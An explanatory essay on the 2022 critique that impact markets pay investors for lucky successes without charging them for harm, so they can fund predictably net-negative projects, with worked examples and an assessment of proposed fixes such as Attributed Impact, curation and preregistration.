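# The critique that impact markets reward net-negative risky projects

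## How impact markets work and how the dispute began

Impact markets let investors fund a charitable project and later sell their stake to a philanthropist if the project turns out well. In June 2022, Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that such markets reward people when a project does good but don't penalize them when it does harm, so investors may back a project that everybody expects to do more harm than good.

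The post appeared on the EA Forum, an online discussion board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. Impact markets barely existed at the time. A three-person team called Impact Markets (Dawn Drescher, Dony Christie and Matt Brooks) had opened a small website the month before and had about $10,000 to spend. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were concerned with larger future markets, especially markets in projects that affect existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

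### One project, four steps

The funding platform Manifund has since run markets of this kind, and its *Impact certificates* gives a benign example. A research team needs at least $5,000 to build a forecasting model that would help prevent pandemics. It issues impact certificates, which are tradable claims to a share of the credit for the project. An investor called Ivan pays $3,000 for half of the certificates, which values the whole project at $6,000, and other investors buy the rest. In this example the project succeeds, and three months later the model predicts the course of a pandemic well enough for hospitals to act on it. A philanthropic body, the Good Foundation, decides that the result was worth $18,000 and offers to buy all the certificates at that valuation. Ivan receives $9,000 for his half, a profit of $6,000.

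If the model had been useless, the foundation would have bought nothing and Ivan would have lost $3,000. That was the most he could lose, no matter how much the project harmed other people.

The Good Foundation is what people in this debate call a retroactive funder, or retro funder: a philanthropic buyer who pays for a project after seeing how it turned out. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*, prefers "final oracular funder" and compares the whole arrangement to venture capital, with charity founders in the place of start-up founders. Ivan may be a philanthropist too, but the theory does not need him to be. He can care about nothing except profit. (On Manifund itself investors cannot pocket their gains, for legal reasons, and may only pass them on to charity.)

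An auction sets the opening price on Manifund. Each investor names a sum to invest and a valuation for the project, and the platform works down from the highest valuation until all the shares are sold. Every successful bidder pays the price set by the lowest successful bid. Suppose four investors offer $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three sums total $6,000, enough to buy the entire project at a $6,000 valuation, so those three investors get all the shares and the fourth gets none. If the bids together fall short of the founder's minimum, no money changes hands. After a project is funded, investors can keep trading its shares as news comes in.

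According to the EA Forum's reference entry, *Certificate of impact*, the holder of a certificate can claim credit for the project's impact, and the organisation that did the work must acknowledge that it has sold that credit. Drescher and Brooks of the Impact Markets team defined a certificate in more commercial terms, as describing an action and entitling its owner to a fraction of any future retroactive funding for it. Buyers get no copyright and no dividends. A certificate has no profits behind it, unlike a company share, so its value depends on the prospect that a philanthropist will one day want it. One commenter under the June 2022 post remarked that without altruistic final buyers the market would be a confidence game. An investor choosing between projects is therefore trying to guess what retroactive funders will pay for.

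It therefore matters whether retro funders think they are paying for a project's ex ante value or its ex post value. The ex ante value is what people could reasonably have expected the project to be worth before it began, counting possible harms. The ex post value is what people judge it to have been worth once they know the results. Suppose the pandemic model had a one-in-three chance of working, and would do $18,000 worth of good if it worked and nothing otherwise. Its ex ante value is a third of $18,000, or $6,000, while its ex post value is either $18,000 or zero. At those odds, Ivan paid a fair price for his stake.

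If a project can do harm, its ex ante and ex post values can differ in sign as well as size. A commenter under Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post gave the example of Bob, whose project has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. Its ex ante value is minus half a life (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5), but if it saves the life, its ex post value is one life saved. A project with a negative ex ante value is net-negative even if it turns out well.

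### Why anyone wanted such a market

Ordinary grantmakers read a proposal, form a view of the people behind it, and pay before there are any results, so they have to predict what will work. A retro funder can wait and see. The best-known statement of the principle comes from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who wrote in a 2021 post for Optimism, a project built on Ethereum, that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. Alexander, whom Manifund quotes, gives the example that penicillin obviously worked and flying cars obviously didn't.

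In an impact market, investors still have to predict which projects will succeed, but they risk their own money, so no charitable funds are lost if they guess badly. Unlike most grant committees, an investor who keeps choosing failed projects goes broke.

In the team's reply to the June post, Drescher concluded that retroactive funding cuts a funder's work by a factor of ten if the funder expects 10% of grantees to succeed. A conventional funder who wants ten successes has to evaluate a hundred proposals, whereas a retroactive funder looks at the ten projects that worked.

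The arithmetic is fair given its assumptions, but it saves the retro funder work rather than money. If a hundred projects cost $10,000 each and ten succeed, investors have spent $1 million, and they will not invest again unless the ten successes sell for at least $100,000 each. Drescher accepted this, writing that funders would pay correspondingly higher rewards. The factor of ten also assumes that the funder doesn't have to review failures. Founders and investors have an incentive to present disappointing results as good ones, and the more of them who do so, the more the funder has to check.

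The better argument for impact markets may be their reach. A foundation tends to hear about projects from people it already knows. Drescher expected seed investors to outnumber current grant evaluators by orders of magnitude, and to include people from other cultures and professions who would back founders they knew personally. These investors could also fund projects too small to be worth a big funder's time; Manifund takes proposals for as little as $250. Founders can keep some of the certificates, so they earn more if the project goes well. They can also give certificates to people who help, much as a start-up pays its early staff partly in shares.

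There was little evidence for any of this in 2022. When a commenter pointed out that funders could scale up grantmaking in other ways, for instance by using forecasters to extend the judgements of an expert panel, Drescher guessed that a scheme based on prediction markets might be a bit over ten times as good as existing practice, and an impact market over a hundred times as good. A more sympathetic commenter in the same thread conceded that impact markets had barely been tested outside a few experiments on the Optimism blockchain. The theoretical case is still reasonable, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt did not dispute that markets could help identify good projects that ordinary funders miss. They objected that the markets would also reward risky projects that are net-negative.

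### From 2014 to June 2022

The idea goes back to November 2014, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Certificates of impact* that people who do something good should be able to issue a certificate for it and sell it to a philanthropist. A reply to the post used America's National Science Foundation as an example. Instead of funding promising research, the foundation could buy research that had already produced results, and other people would finance the work because they expected the foundation to buy it later.

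In the same discussion, one reader imagined saving the life of a man who turns out to be an axe murderer. The owner of that certificate might have to pay somebody to take it, and would more likely hide it, so the reader argued that certificates would not make people bear the good and bad consequences of their actions equally. Someone replied, conceding that the system offered no protection against people doing bad things and left that to the usual mechanisms, such as the law. Another commenter objected in a single line that the scheme would encourage risky altruism such as "enacting big political changes or developing risky tech". Nobody in the thread developed the point further.

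In 2015, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried the idea out with The Impact Purchase, a small scheme that bought credit for work people had already done. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) explains their reasons for the scheme. Christiano offered $10,000 of experimental funding in February, and Grace reported on the first round of purchases in April. One participant, Ben Kuhn, wrote about the experience in "I just sold half of a blog post".

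It is harder to say who first saw that certificates could make a bad gamble profitable. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt write in a footnote that it was probably Ryan Carey, another contributor to the forum. Ofer made the argument in a short note on the forum, probably on 4 October 2020, since the backlinks under Christiano's post include a comment of that date on Ofer's page. Ofer worried that reckless projects become worth starting if the people judging a finished project ignore dangers that it ran and happened to escape. Ofer later added that Carey's warning may have prompted the thought.

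Interest picked up in 2021, much of it from people in cryptocurrency. That July, Jinglan Wang and colleagues (2021) published the plan to which Buterin contributed, *Retroactive public goods funding*. It centred on a "Results Oracle", an online organisation that would reward projects with high social value after the fact. The oracle could pay a project's creators directly, or it could promise a minimum price for a token tied to the project, so anyone trading the token would in effect be betting on how much the oracle would eventually pay. The Optimism team pledged its profits from processing transactions to such experiments, though it had none at the time.

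Drescher published "Toward Impact Markets" on 15 March 2022. Saul Munn's *Link Collection* (2023) recommends it as a comprehensive account of the benefits, the risks and some proposed solutions. The team said its members had spent the nine months from June 2021 thinking about almost nothing but the risks. Drescher coined the term "distribution mismatch" for the gap between investors' losses, which stop at their stake, and a project's harm, which has no such limit. Drescher also proposed a remedy, Attributed Impact, under which a project is worth no more than the lower of its ex ante and ex post values. The organisers had therefore described the problem at length three months before the best-known critique of them appeared, and they and their critics disagreed about whether anyone could control it.

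On 1 June 2022, Christie, Drescher and Brooks announced the team's first public trial. They and other interested funders would spend about $10,000 buying the impact of EA Forum posts written in May and June. They promised to value posts according to how "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky" they were. They also told authors not to take money from investors in advance, because of securities law. That left out the second of the four steps, which is the source of most of the promised benefits and of the trouble with profit-seeking investors. Drescher, in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, later called seed investment a key feature of impact markets that the team had omitted for legal reasons. Without it, the trial was closer to an essay prize than to a market, so it could reveal little about how investors would behave.

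Ofer objected in the comments anyway. The announcement mentioned Attributed Impact only under the heading "Other less important details", but summarized the team's goal as paying for outcomes, not promises. Ofer feared that readers would conclude that future retro funders would buy whatever results they liked, and that this belief would spread along with the markets. Ofer also recommended barring posts about AI and biological risks from the contest, arguing that authors cannot reliably predict which posts the judges will consider non-risky.

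The full critique followed on 21 June. Cotton-Barratt had already been working with Drescher on rules for how people should word and divide certificates. He had also taken part in the discussion under Christiano's original post, where another commenter mentions his doubts about whether old certificates would keep their value.

That background may explain the tone of the conclusion. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wrote that launching impact markets "seems to us (non-robustly) net-negative", a tentative judgement that further argument could overturn. They thought that impact markets could have "very high potential" if someone found a robust way to remove the risk, and they welcomed research into how different funding structures compare. Until then, they wanted nobody to launch a market without at least a weak consensus in the effective altruism community. Their criticism did not extend to collaborators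 agreeing explicitly on how to split the credit for a project without a retro funder waiting to buy it, and they were in favour of trying that straight away.

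## Why a project expected to do harm can still attract investors

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* has four premises:

- Retro funders pay for projects that turned out well.
- Nobody can make certificate holders pay when a project turns out badly.
- Investors value a certificate by the payout they expect from it.
- Some projects could do either great good or great harm.

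If all four hold, investors will sometimes pay for a project that everybody expects to be harmful, because of Drescher's distribution mismatch. A certificate is worth nothing whether the project ended in disaster or had no effect, so an investor has no financial reason to care which of the two happens.

Let V be the project's value to the world in dollars, negative if it does harm. The project's ex ante value is E[V], the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A retro funder will pay at most V if V is positive and nothing if it is negative, so the payout is at most max(V, 0), the larger of V and zero. The certificates are therefore worth up to E[max(V, 0)]. They may sell for less, because the funder may pay less than a success was worth and because investors want a reward for waiting and taking risks.

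The difference between the two quantities has a simple meaning:

E[max(V, 0)] − E[V] = E[max(−V, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected harm, which is the size of each harmful outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all such outcomes. So the market can overvalue a project by exactly the amount of harm people expect it to do. If a project can't do any harm, like the pandemic model Ivan invested in, the market doesn't overvalue it in this way.

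### The malaria example

In *Impact Markets*, Alexander gives the example of a $1 million project to cure malaria in Senegal. It has a 75% chance of producing $5 million in benefits and a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. Its expected value is 0.75 × $5 million − 0.25 × $100 million, or −$21.25 million, so a regular charity would turn it down. (Alexander gets −$20 million by counting the benefit as certain.)

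A profit-seeking investor would not count the harm a project is expected to do. Suppose there is a 75% chance that foundations see a happy, malaria-free country and pay $5 million for the project's certificates, and a 25% chance that nobody buys them. The investor's expected payout is 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million on an investment of $1 million. Subtracting the expected harm of $25 million would lower that figure to −$21.25 million.

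The investor also has plenty of room for error. The investment would break even if foundations paid only $1.33 million for a success, a little over a quarter of what it was worth, or if they paid the full $5 million but the chance of success were only 20% and the chance of mass cancer 80%. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the expected payout, which would still be $3.75 million if the side effects did $100 billion of harm rather than $100 million.

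The investment in this example makes money even if the founder, the investor and the project's fiercest critic all judge the odds correctly and agree that the project is a terrible idea. According to a reply on the June 2022 post, the mismatch would exist even if everyone in the world held the same beliefs. The reply was to a commenter who had attributed the problem to the market reflecting the optimists' view when people disagree about whether a project is good. Better forecasting would not fix the mismatch either, since a perfect forecaster would also pay up to $3.75 million.

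The critique's most disputable premise is that funders will pay for a good outcome even if the project was expected to do harm. Funders could refuse, and most of the proposed fixes try to get them to. This is hard, partly because a lucky gamble looks wiser in hindsight than it was, and partly because one careless buyer is enough to attract investors.

### The price follows the most generous buyer

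According to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, the price of a certificate tracks the most that any future retro funder will pay for it. If ninety-nine foundations refuse to buy the malaria certificates and the hundredth will pay $5 million, the certificates are worth $5 million. The cautious foundations can't lower the price by abstaining.

The two critics acknowledged that ordinary grants have a similar weakness, because a project needs only one funder to believe in it. But a grantmaker has to believe in the project in advance. An investor in an impact market can also profit from uncertainty about the outcome, and needs only a reasonable chance that someone will later like the result.

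A commenter suggested that people who think a project harmful could say so on the forum, where retro funders would read the warning, and the price of its certificates would fall. Ofer replied with a hypothetical in which everyone in effective altruism believed that creating the AI company OpenAI was net-negative. (Ofer was not claiming that it was.) If investors saw a 10% chance that some future retro funder would pay $1 billion, plus interest, for OpenAI's certificates, the certificates would be worth $100 million despite the warnings. The warnings might persuade every current funder but have no effect on one who appears later.

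The same dispute had come up in the comments on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a forum post by a cryptocurrency investor who funds work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One commenter roughly estimated that safeguards would cut a bad project's price to a tenth of its level without them only if investors thought it less than 10% likely that even one relevant funder would judge the project to have been a good bet. That condition will rarely hold if anybody can become a retro funder.

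Drescher doubted that investors would put much money into a bet so unlikely to pay off. They might have to wait five or even twenty years for a buyer who might never appear, when they could earn 10–30% a year elsewhere without risk. Those returns are very high, but the wait does matter. Ofer's figure of $100 million holds only if the eventual buyer pays interest. If the buyer pays a flat $1 billion instead, the certificates are worth about $62 million today with a five-year wait at 10% a year, and only about half a million with a twenty-year wait at 30%. Drescher compared such speculation to buying thousands of domain names in the hope of reselling a few, which people do only while the names are very cheap.

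The reply was that the investors need not be reckless outsiders. Among a hundred well-meaning funders, a few would probably judge that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic or EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that works on emerging diseases, had been a good bet from the start, and they might be wrong. Drescher answered that altruistic funders already gave such organisations money directly, so it was hard to see what difference a market would make. That seems right for famous organisations with many backers, but it is less reassuring about projects that only the market's investors would fund.

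### Projects that no ordinary funder chose

In a thought experiment by Ofer, somebody launches an impact market without safeguards, and effective altruist funders pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years. There are no other final buyers. Because of the pledge, investors fund one set of projects, X. Another set, Y, goes unfunded because the $10 million is no longer available for grants. The market does good only if X is worth more than Y.

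Ofer tentatively thought X would be worth less than Y. A funder would have judged each project in Y to be a good idea in advance. Investors picked the projects in X because they had a chance of turning out very well, and no funder in effective altruism would have paid for them otherwise. Ofer later made the stronger claim that X as a whole probably does harm. This would be worse than the usual unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the one who most overrates a harmful action takes it. The curse needs at least one person who sincerely thinks the action is a good idea, but an impact market can lead to a harmful project without one.

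The argument's weak point is its assumption that funders would reject any project that has no funder. Many good projects go unfunded because nobody with money has heard of them, and Ofer accepted that an efficient market would fund some of these. But the market can't reliably separate them from the harmful ones. Ofer also edited the selection claim into a weaker one that is easier to defend, changing projects "selected for being" net-negative to projects "more likely than otherwise" to be net-negative.

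*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk and for which Linch evaluated proposals. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects that the fund rejected. In one case, the fund's managers couldn't see how a proposal full of fashionable terms differed from ordinary research into making AI more capable. In others, Linch found credible evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism or faked data. Some donors backed projects because they felt sure that the fund would approve them, when it had already turned them down.

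These cases show that applicants can keep looking until they find a less careful funder, but not that most rejected projects are harmful. Linch wrote that the most common reason for rejection was that the likely results didn't justify the cost. Linch also described one application that another grantmaker funded, apparently with fewer checks, and none of Linch's worries came true.

They are still better evidence than anything in the June 2022 thread, where a commenter asked whether the unilateralist's curse had ever happened. The commenter suspected that it was almost entirely hypothetical and had mostly served to stifle new ideas. Ofer suggested that if COVID-19 came from an experiment meant to prevent future pandemics, then perhaps many people had considered funding such experiments and nearly all had decided against it. The commenter found it hard to believe that any version of the lab-leak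 theory involved scrupulous altruists. A reply cited a proposal that the president of EcoHealth Alliance had co-submitted to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which rejected it. But a rejected proposal is an example of the curse only if somebody else then funded the work and it did harm, and nobody in the thread showed that.

Someone else described pitching effective altruism to a billionaire employer in 2015 and perhaps putting him off for good. Another reader objected that this wasn't the unilateralist's curse unless several other people had had the same chance and held back. So the sceptic was right that the thread contained no clear case. This weakens both the argument about generous buyers and the critics' demand that the community agree before anyone launched a market. It doesn't affect the malaria example, where everyone agrees about the project.

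### Why AI, virology and movement building

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about two areas: human-made existential risks, such as those from AI and engineered viruses, and efforts to build the effective altruism movement. A project in these areas can accidentally do a lot of damage, for example by publicising dangerous information, running a hazardous experiment in machine learning or virology, intensifying the race between AI companies, or putting influential people off with a clumsy campaign.

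It is also very hard to tell whether such a project did good, even years later. Ofer thought that nobody could reliably say whether the creation of OpenAI or Anthropic had been net-positive. A retro funder may therefore be guessing almost as much as the investor was, even though recognising success is supposed to be the easy job. Ofer also thought public criticism wouldn't help much, because people avoid attacking their colleagues' work, and calling an experiment dangerous in public can itself spread the danger.

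A commenter pointed out to Ofer that anyone who wants to make AI more powerful can already raise money for a start-up. Ofer agreed, but said it may be impossible to make money by publishing a post with a transformative insight into how to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. With an impact market, the author could sell certificates in the post, which might be worth a fortune if the insight proved hugely beneficial and would be worth nothing if it led to catastrophe.

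The commenter replied that people could already publish such posts and that moderators could remove them. Ofer thought that removing a post might only draw attention to it. Ofer was also confident that almost all alignment researchers would put the chance of extreme harm above 10% if such a post had a transformative effect. A market that counts that harm as zero gives people one more reason to publish. The commenter wrote that Ofer had changed their mind. Another participant suggested that the market could also pay people to flag or criticise dangerous posts, although the insight would usually be public by then.

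Someone designing such markets had reached a similar conclusion under *being an individual alignment grantmaker*. Much of the progress in AI comes from new knowledge and better software, which everyone can use once they exist. Impact markets are meant to reward public goods of this kind. The designer therefore expected the existing designs to speed up AI and make the alignment problem worse on balance.

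### Start-ups, limited liability and prizes

In the June 2022 thread, a commenter whom others call Austin (apparently Austin Chen, later of Manifund) asked how this differed from ordinary start-up investing. Start-up investors also profit from success and walk away from failure, and no special mechanism stops them from backing harmful companies. Laws on pollution and labour would apply to impact projects too. Austin expected an impact market to do better than for-profit investing because its final buyers would be trying to do good. Asking for extra safeguards seemed to Austin like "an isolated demand for rigor".

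This objection accepts all four premises but denies that they are a reason to avoid impact markets in particular. One reply was that a start-up's activity usually grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and the people it hurts can sue, whereas the danger in an impact market comes from one-off actions that nobody can undo. Three years earlier, Kulveit (2019) had made a related point in *How x-risk projects are different from startups*, arguing that the value of a failed start-up usually can't fall far below zero, while even a small team trying to influence the long-term future can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than its project. This perhaps understates the harm start-ups can do, since some build dangerous technology. Alexander conceded that plenty of businesses make the world worse, but thought that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard because their purpose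 is to make it better.

Ordinary grantmaking is a fairer comparison than start-ups, because the money for the projects comes mostly from charity in the long run. Ordinary grantmakers do count possible harm. One commenter argued that if investors move their savings out of harmful companies and into charitable projects, the world may gain even if some of the projects are bad. But the investors expect philanthropists to repay them with money that would otherwise have gone to grants.

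Another commenter compared impact markets to limited liability, the rule that a company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Owners were once liable for all of a business's debts. Societies changed the rule because people were too frightened of losing everything to back new ventures, and they accepted some recklessness in return. Perhaps the same fear keeps too many people from starting ambitious charitable projects. The commenter said projects to reduce existential risk might be an exception, but didn't think this was obvious. The analogy is a good argument for capping investors' losses in general, but it works less well for a project that might contribute to a global catastrophe, because nobody could compensate the victims under any liability rule.

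The Impact Markets team preferred to compare its scheme to a prize contest. Prize committees also judge finished work and may reward a gamble that paid off, yet prizes "don't routinely seem to cause catastrophes". The team also argued that anyone with some money and a large Twitter following could already offer a reward for dangerous research. Ofer answered that there was no large-scale retroactive funding for work on existential risk at the time, and that most of the people an impact market would attract would not have arranged the same thing over Twitter.

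The record of prizes is mildly reassuring, but prizes differ from impact markets in two ways. Contestants usually fund their own work, whereas an impact market connects projects with investors, which makes larger projects possible. Many contests also end within months, when the judges know little more than they did at the start. Drescher raised this second point while trying to write out Ofer's side of the debate, in a dialogue that Ofer disowned as a whole, and thought that an impact market might eventually run in cycles of a year or two. The longer the wait, the more a project's ex post value can differ from its ex ante value.

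### Whether the benefits could outweigh the harm

The commenter who raised limited liability also objected that the critics had listed the downsides of impact markets without weighing them against the benefits. This objection challenges the critics' conclusion but not their premises, because an impact market could fund some net-negative projects and still do more good than harm overall.

Ofer proposed a test that compares two estimates of the expected value of a randomly chosen project with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The first estimate includes all possible outcomes, and the second assumes that nothing goes badly wrong. If the second is much higher, Ofer argued, people should be very sceptical of impact markets, because investors will act on something close to the second estimate. Ofer thought that most projects able to prevent such a catastrophe also had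 a substantial chance of causing one.

Austin disagreed in the comments on Linch's post in 2023, using two hypothetical sets of a hundred projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do roughly nothing. Funding all of them produces a net gain of 600, and a cautious funder who picks only the ten most promising may well miss the one that matters. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000, so careful screening becomes important. Austin's intuition was that the world looks more like the first case, because the best projects do much more good than the worst ones do harm, and the best ones often don't look impressive at the start.

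Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, was more worried about bad projects. A funder might back someone whose outreach is combative and unconvincing, or someone who handles dangerous information carelessly, and cause harm far greater than the loss of the grant money.

Neither of them had data on how often such things happen, which probably varies by field. A project to distribute mosquito nets seems unlikely to do harm on the scale of an engineered virus. One commenter in the June 2022 thread suggested going ahead with impact markets but keeping existential risk out of them. Austin's numbers also show why investors can't settle the question. If retro funders had perfect foresight and paid in full for every success, the market would value the certificates in the first hundred projects at 1,000 units in total, and those in the second hundred, which together do more harm than good, at 2,000.

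## Proposed fixes and where each one fails

The malaria investor profits because a success earns $5 million and nobody can collect $100 million from the investor after a disaster. People on both sides of the debate proposed ways to change this. Some wanted new rules for what funders pay, some wanted to keep dangerous projects and careless buyers out of the market, and some wanted to make harm expensive. This section tests each fix on Alexander's malaria project, using illustrative calculations that nobody in the debate made.

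### Paying only for good bets

Drescher's main answer was Attributed Impact. A retro funder who follows this rule estimates what a project was worth in prospect and what it turned out to be worth, and takes the lower figure:

Attributed Impact = min(ex ante value, ex post value)

The malaria project's ex ante value is −$21.25 million, and its ex post value is $5 million if it succeeds. The lower figure is negative, so the funder pays nothing even for a success, and an investor who expects this won't put in the $1 million. Drescher compared the rule to how people judge a doctor who treats a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. They think the doctor did wrong even if the patient survives and the headache goes away.

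Taken literally, the rule would also prevent good projects from being funded. The pandemic model had a one-in-three chance of success and an ex ante value of $6,000. Under the rule, a funder would pay $6,000 if it succeeded, so investors could expect only $2,000 on average, but the project needs at least $5,000. In general, if a harmless project succeeds with probability p and a success is worth V, investors can expect p²V rather than pV. To attract investors, a project with a 10% chance of success would have to be worth a hundred times its cost if it succeeded, instead of ten times.

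A funder could avoid this by using the ex ante value only as a pass-or-fail test and paying in full for any success that passes. But small errors in estimating that value then become expensive. A funder who mistakenly puts the malaria project's ex ante value at plus $100,000 would pay $100,000 under the literal rule and $5 million under the pass-or-fail test.

Either version needs funders to adopt it. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some funders to prefer a simpler rule, such as "you should buy impact that you like". Simple rules spread more easily, and a team that wants more users has a reason to promote them. The Impact Markets team replied that Attributed Impact only spelled out what most effective altruists already believe, and that it could be explained in one sentence: people must see the impact as good and non-risky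 before the action.

Investors' beliefs about the funders matter more than the funders' behavior. Let q be the chance that at least one funder ignores or misapplies the rule and pays the full $5 million for a success. The malaria investor's expected payout is q × $3.75 million, which is more than the $1 million cost if q is above 1/3.75, or about 27%. So the rule can stop this project without perfect compliance. But if a success were worth $50 million, and the disaster were also ten times worse, a 2.7% chance of finding such a funder would be enough to cover the investor's cost. The rule is weakest against projects with enormous upsides, which are the ones the critics worried about most.

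### Judging a bet after it has paid off

A funder who sincerely wants to follow the rule must estimate a project's ex ante value after the fact, usually knowing that the project went well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warned that hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, would push these estimates up. Investors can anticipate the bias, so it raises the price of certificates from the start.

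Only a severe bias would make the malaria project look worth funding. Its ex ante value is positive only if the chance of mass cancer is below about 4.8% (5/105), so a funder would have to estimate a 25% risk at less than 4.8%. If the true risk were 6%, though, the ex ante value would be −$1.3 million, and slightly underestimating the risk would make it seem positive.

One defender of impact markets answered that retro funders have strictly more information than ordinary funders, and that someone can warn them about the bias. But most of the extra information is the result itself, which they are supposed to ignore when they estimate the ex ante value. Ignoring it is hard, partly because a good result is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared.

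Drescher relayed a remedy suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Founders would preregister their projects by issuing the certificates before they start, and would also open a prediction market where people bet on the project's Attributed Impact. Years later, a retro funder could look up the prices from before the project began. Preregistration would also stop a founder from trying twenty risky projects in private and submitting only the ones that worked.

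Somebody still has to judge the bets, and if the judges share the funders' hindsight bias, traders will try to predict biased verdicts, so the early prices will contain some of the bias too. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would go extinct, either. A commenter in the June 2022 thread suggested a simpler fix, in which founders publish their plans before they begin. A retro funder could later review the original plan and tell the project's early backers that they shouldn't have funded it.

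Projects also change after they start. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a naive version of Attributed Impact would encourage people to launch something safe and add a dangerous part later. The incentive is strongest when a good project is quietly failing, because its certificates are about to become worthless and the founder has little to lose by gambling. Suppose a team starts by handing out mosquito nets, with an ex ante value of $2 million. The nets don't work, so the team switches to the risky malaria cure and gets lucky. A funder who considers only the initial ex ante value and the final outcome, worth $5 million, would take the lower figure and value the project at $2 million, even though the switch had an expected value of −$21.25 million.

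Drescher proposed describing the planned actions in a certificate so precisely that it doesn't cover a switch to different ones. In Drescher's example, someone issues a certificate for handing out 1,000 leaflets at Barbican station in London, is disappointed, and blows up a slaughterhouse instead. The issuer can't sell the attack under the leaflet certificate. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that this would help. Such precise certificates work badly for organisations, which change their plans all the time, and Drescher accepted that founding an organisation was a bad fit for an impact market.

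The same commenter had suggested valuing certificates at the project's lowest expected value at any moment between its start and end. That would make the lucky malaria team's certificates worthless, but it would also punish teams for bad luck. A team whose project almost collapsed after a flood and then recovered would earn only what the project seemed worth at its lowest point.

All of this assumes that funders can recognise a bad bet. Alexander admitted in *Impact Markets* that having to look for possible harm reduces the system's main benefit, which was that funders wouldn't need to predict the results of various plans. But Alexander thought that predicting harm was "a somewhat easier problem" than predicting whether a project will succeed. Ofer thought it was often extremely hard in fields such as AI and virology, where much of the harm is indirect. For example, safety research might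 reassure decision-makers who ought to stay worried. Preventing a small disaster might also prevent the public reaction that would have averted a much bigger one, an idea Ofer took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

They may have had different tasks in mind. Noticing that a project could do harm is fairly easy, and almost any ambitious AI project could. But Attributed Impact requires a funder to weigh the harm against the benefits well enough to tell whether the project is net-positive. A funder can judge a new drug by looking at trials and similar drugs, but has much less evidence about a new AI lab. Ofer's view therefore seems better for the projects the critique was mainly about.

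### Restricting who and what takes part

Drescher described three kinds of curation: reviewing every certificate, admitting only invited issuers, and admitting only invited investors and retro funders. Reviewing certificates has an advantage over any rule for funders, because the reviewer sees the malaria project before anybody knows how it turned out, so hindsight can't bias the decision. If the reviewer notices the cancer risk, the certificates never go on sale. Alexander also suggested that markets refuse to list dangerous projects, but called it "a strong requirement" that market officials be smart enough to spot them. Reviewers could at least look only for harm and let investors guess which projects will succeed.

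A founder rejected by one market can try another. Drescher compared the problem to running a bazaar where thieves might sell stolen goods. If the organisers make it less convenient for thieves than other bazaars, it no longer adds to theft. Ofer replied that retroactive funding has no clear counterpart to the thieves, because the mismatch affects everyone who uses the market. A successful market might also inspire others to open competing ones.

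Limiting who can become a retro funder matters because the most generous buyer sets the price, so careful funders cannot offset careless ones. Suppose 50 retro funders all follow Attributed Impact conscientiously, and each has only a 2% chance of misjudging a given project. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The malaria investment becomes profitable in expectation once that chance reaches 27%, which takes only 16 such funders. With 50, the investor can expect about $2.4 million. A market can therefore become more dangerous as it grows, even if the new funders are as careful as the old ones.

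Independence is a strong assumption, because funders who read the same evaluations will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of an error would stay at 2%. The actual chance is probably between 2% and the figure for independent funders. Still, the calculation is a reason to prefer one thorough shared review to fifty separate ones.

Drescher proposed a different way to keep careful funders influential, called the pot. Investors would pay into a common fund to bet on particular certificates, and an expert jury would spend the fund on projects with high Attributed Impact. Because the pot would grow with the market, richer and less careful funders couldn't easily outspend it. This would give investors a better reason to back good projects, but it wouldn't reduce what a careless funder would pay for the malaria certificates.

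Choosing the first retro funders carefully achieves little if anyone can join later. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about certificates for recruiting new retro funders, because a recruiter can profit by bringing in generous people who ask few questions.

Another option is to exclude projects that affect existential risk. This spares reviewers the hardest judgements but gives up any good the market could do in that area. The exclusion wouldn't stop the malaria project, which is about global health, and the boundary is hard to draw because efforts to build the effective altruism movement can also affect existential risk indirectly. Drescher preferred to restrict the format, concentrating on texts such as articles and papers. When another participant suggested that rewarding forum posts might be fine if those containing dangerous information were excluded, Ofer answered that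 this assumed the problem away. Posts consist of information, so the hard part is telling which ones are harmful.

None of these restrictions works unless somebody can enforce it. That is why Ofer and Cotton-Barratt singled out decentralised markets, which no accountable person can control or shut down. If the certificates are on a blockchain, the organisers can choose what their own gallery displays, but traders can use a different one.

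Even a centralised market may be hard to close. Ofer pointed out that closing it would in effect destroy certificates that people had spent time and money on. Drescher proposed that the organisers instead wind it down by accepting no new certificates, finishing the current prize rounds and letting people export their data. The reply was that the exported data could help another team start a replacement.

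### The builders' own incentives

The people who run an impact market decide whether to launch it, whom to invite as retro funders and which certificates to delete. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argued that these people face the same incentives as the malaria investor. They might earn large sums by selling certificates for creating the market if it does a lot of good, but they won't lose large sums if it does great harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought that so much money could bias even the most careful and altruistic people.

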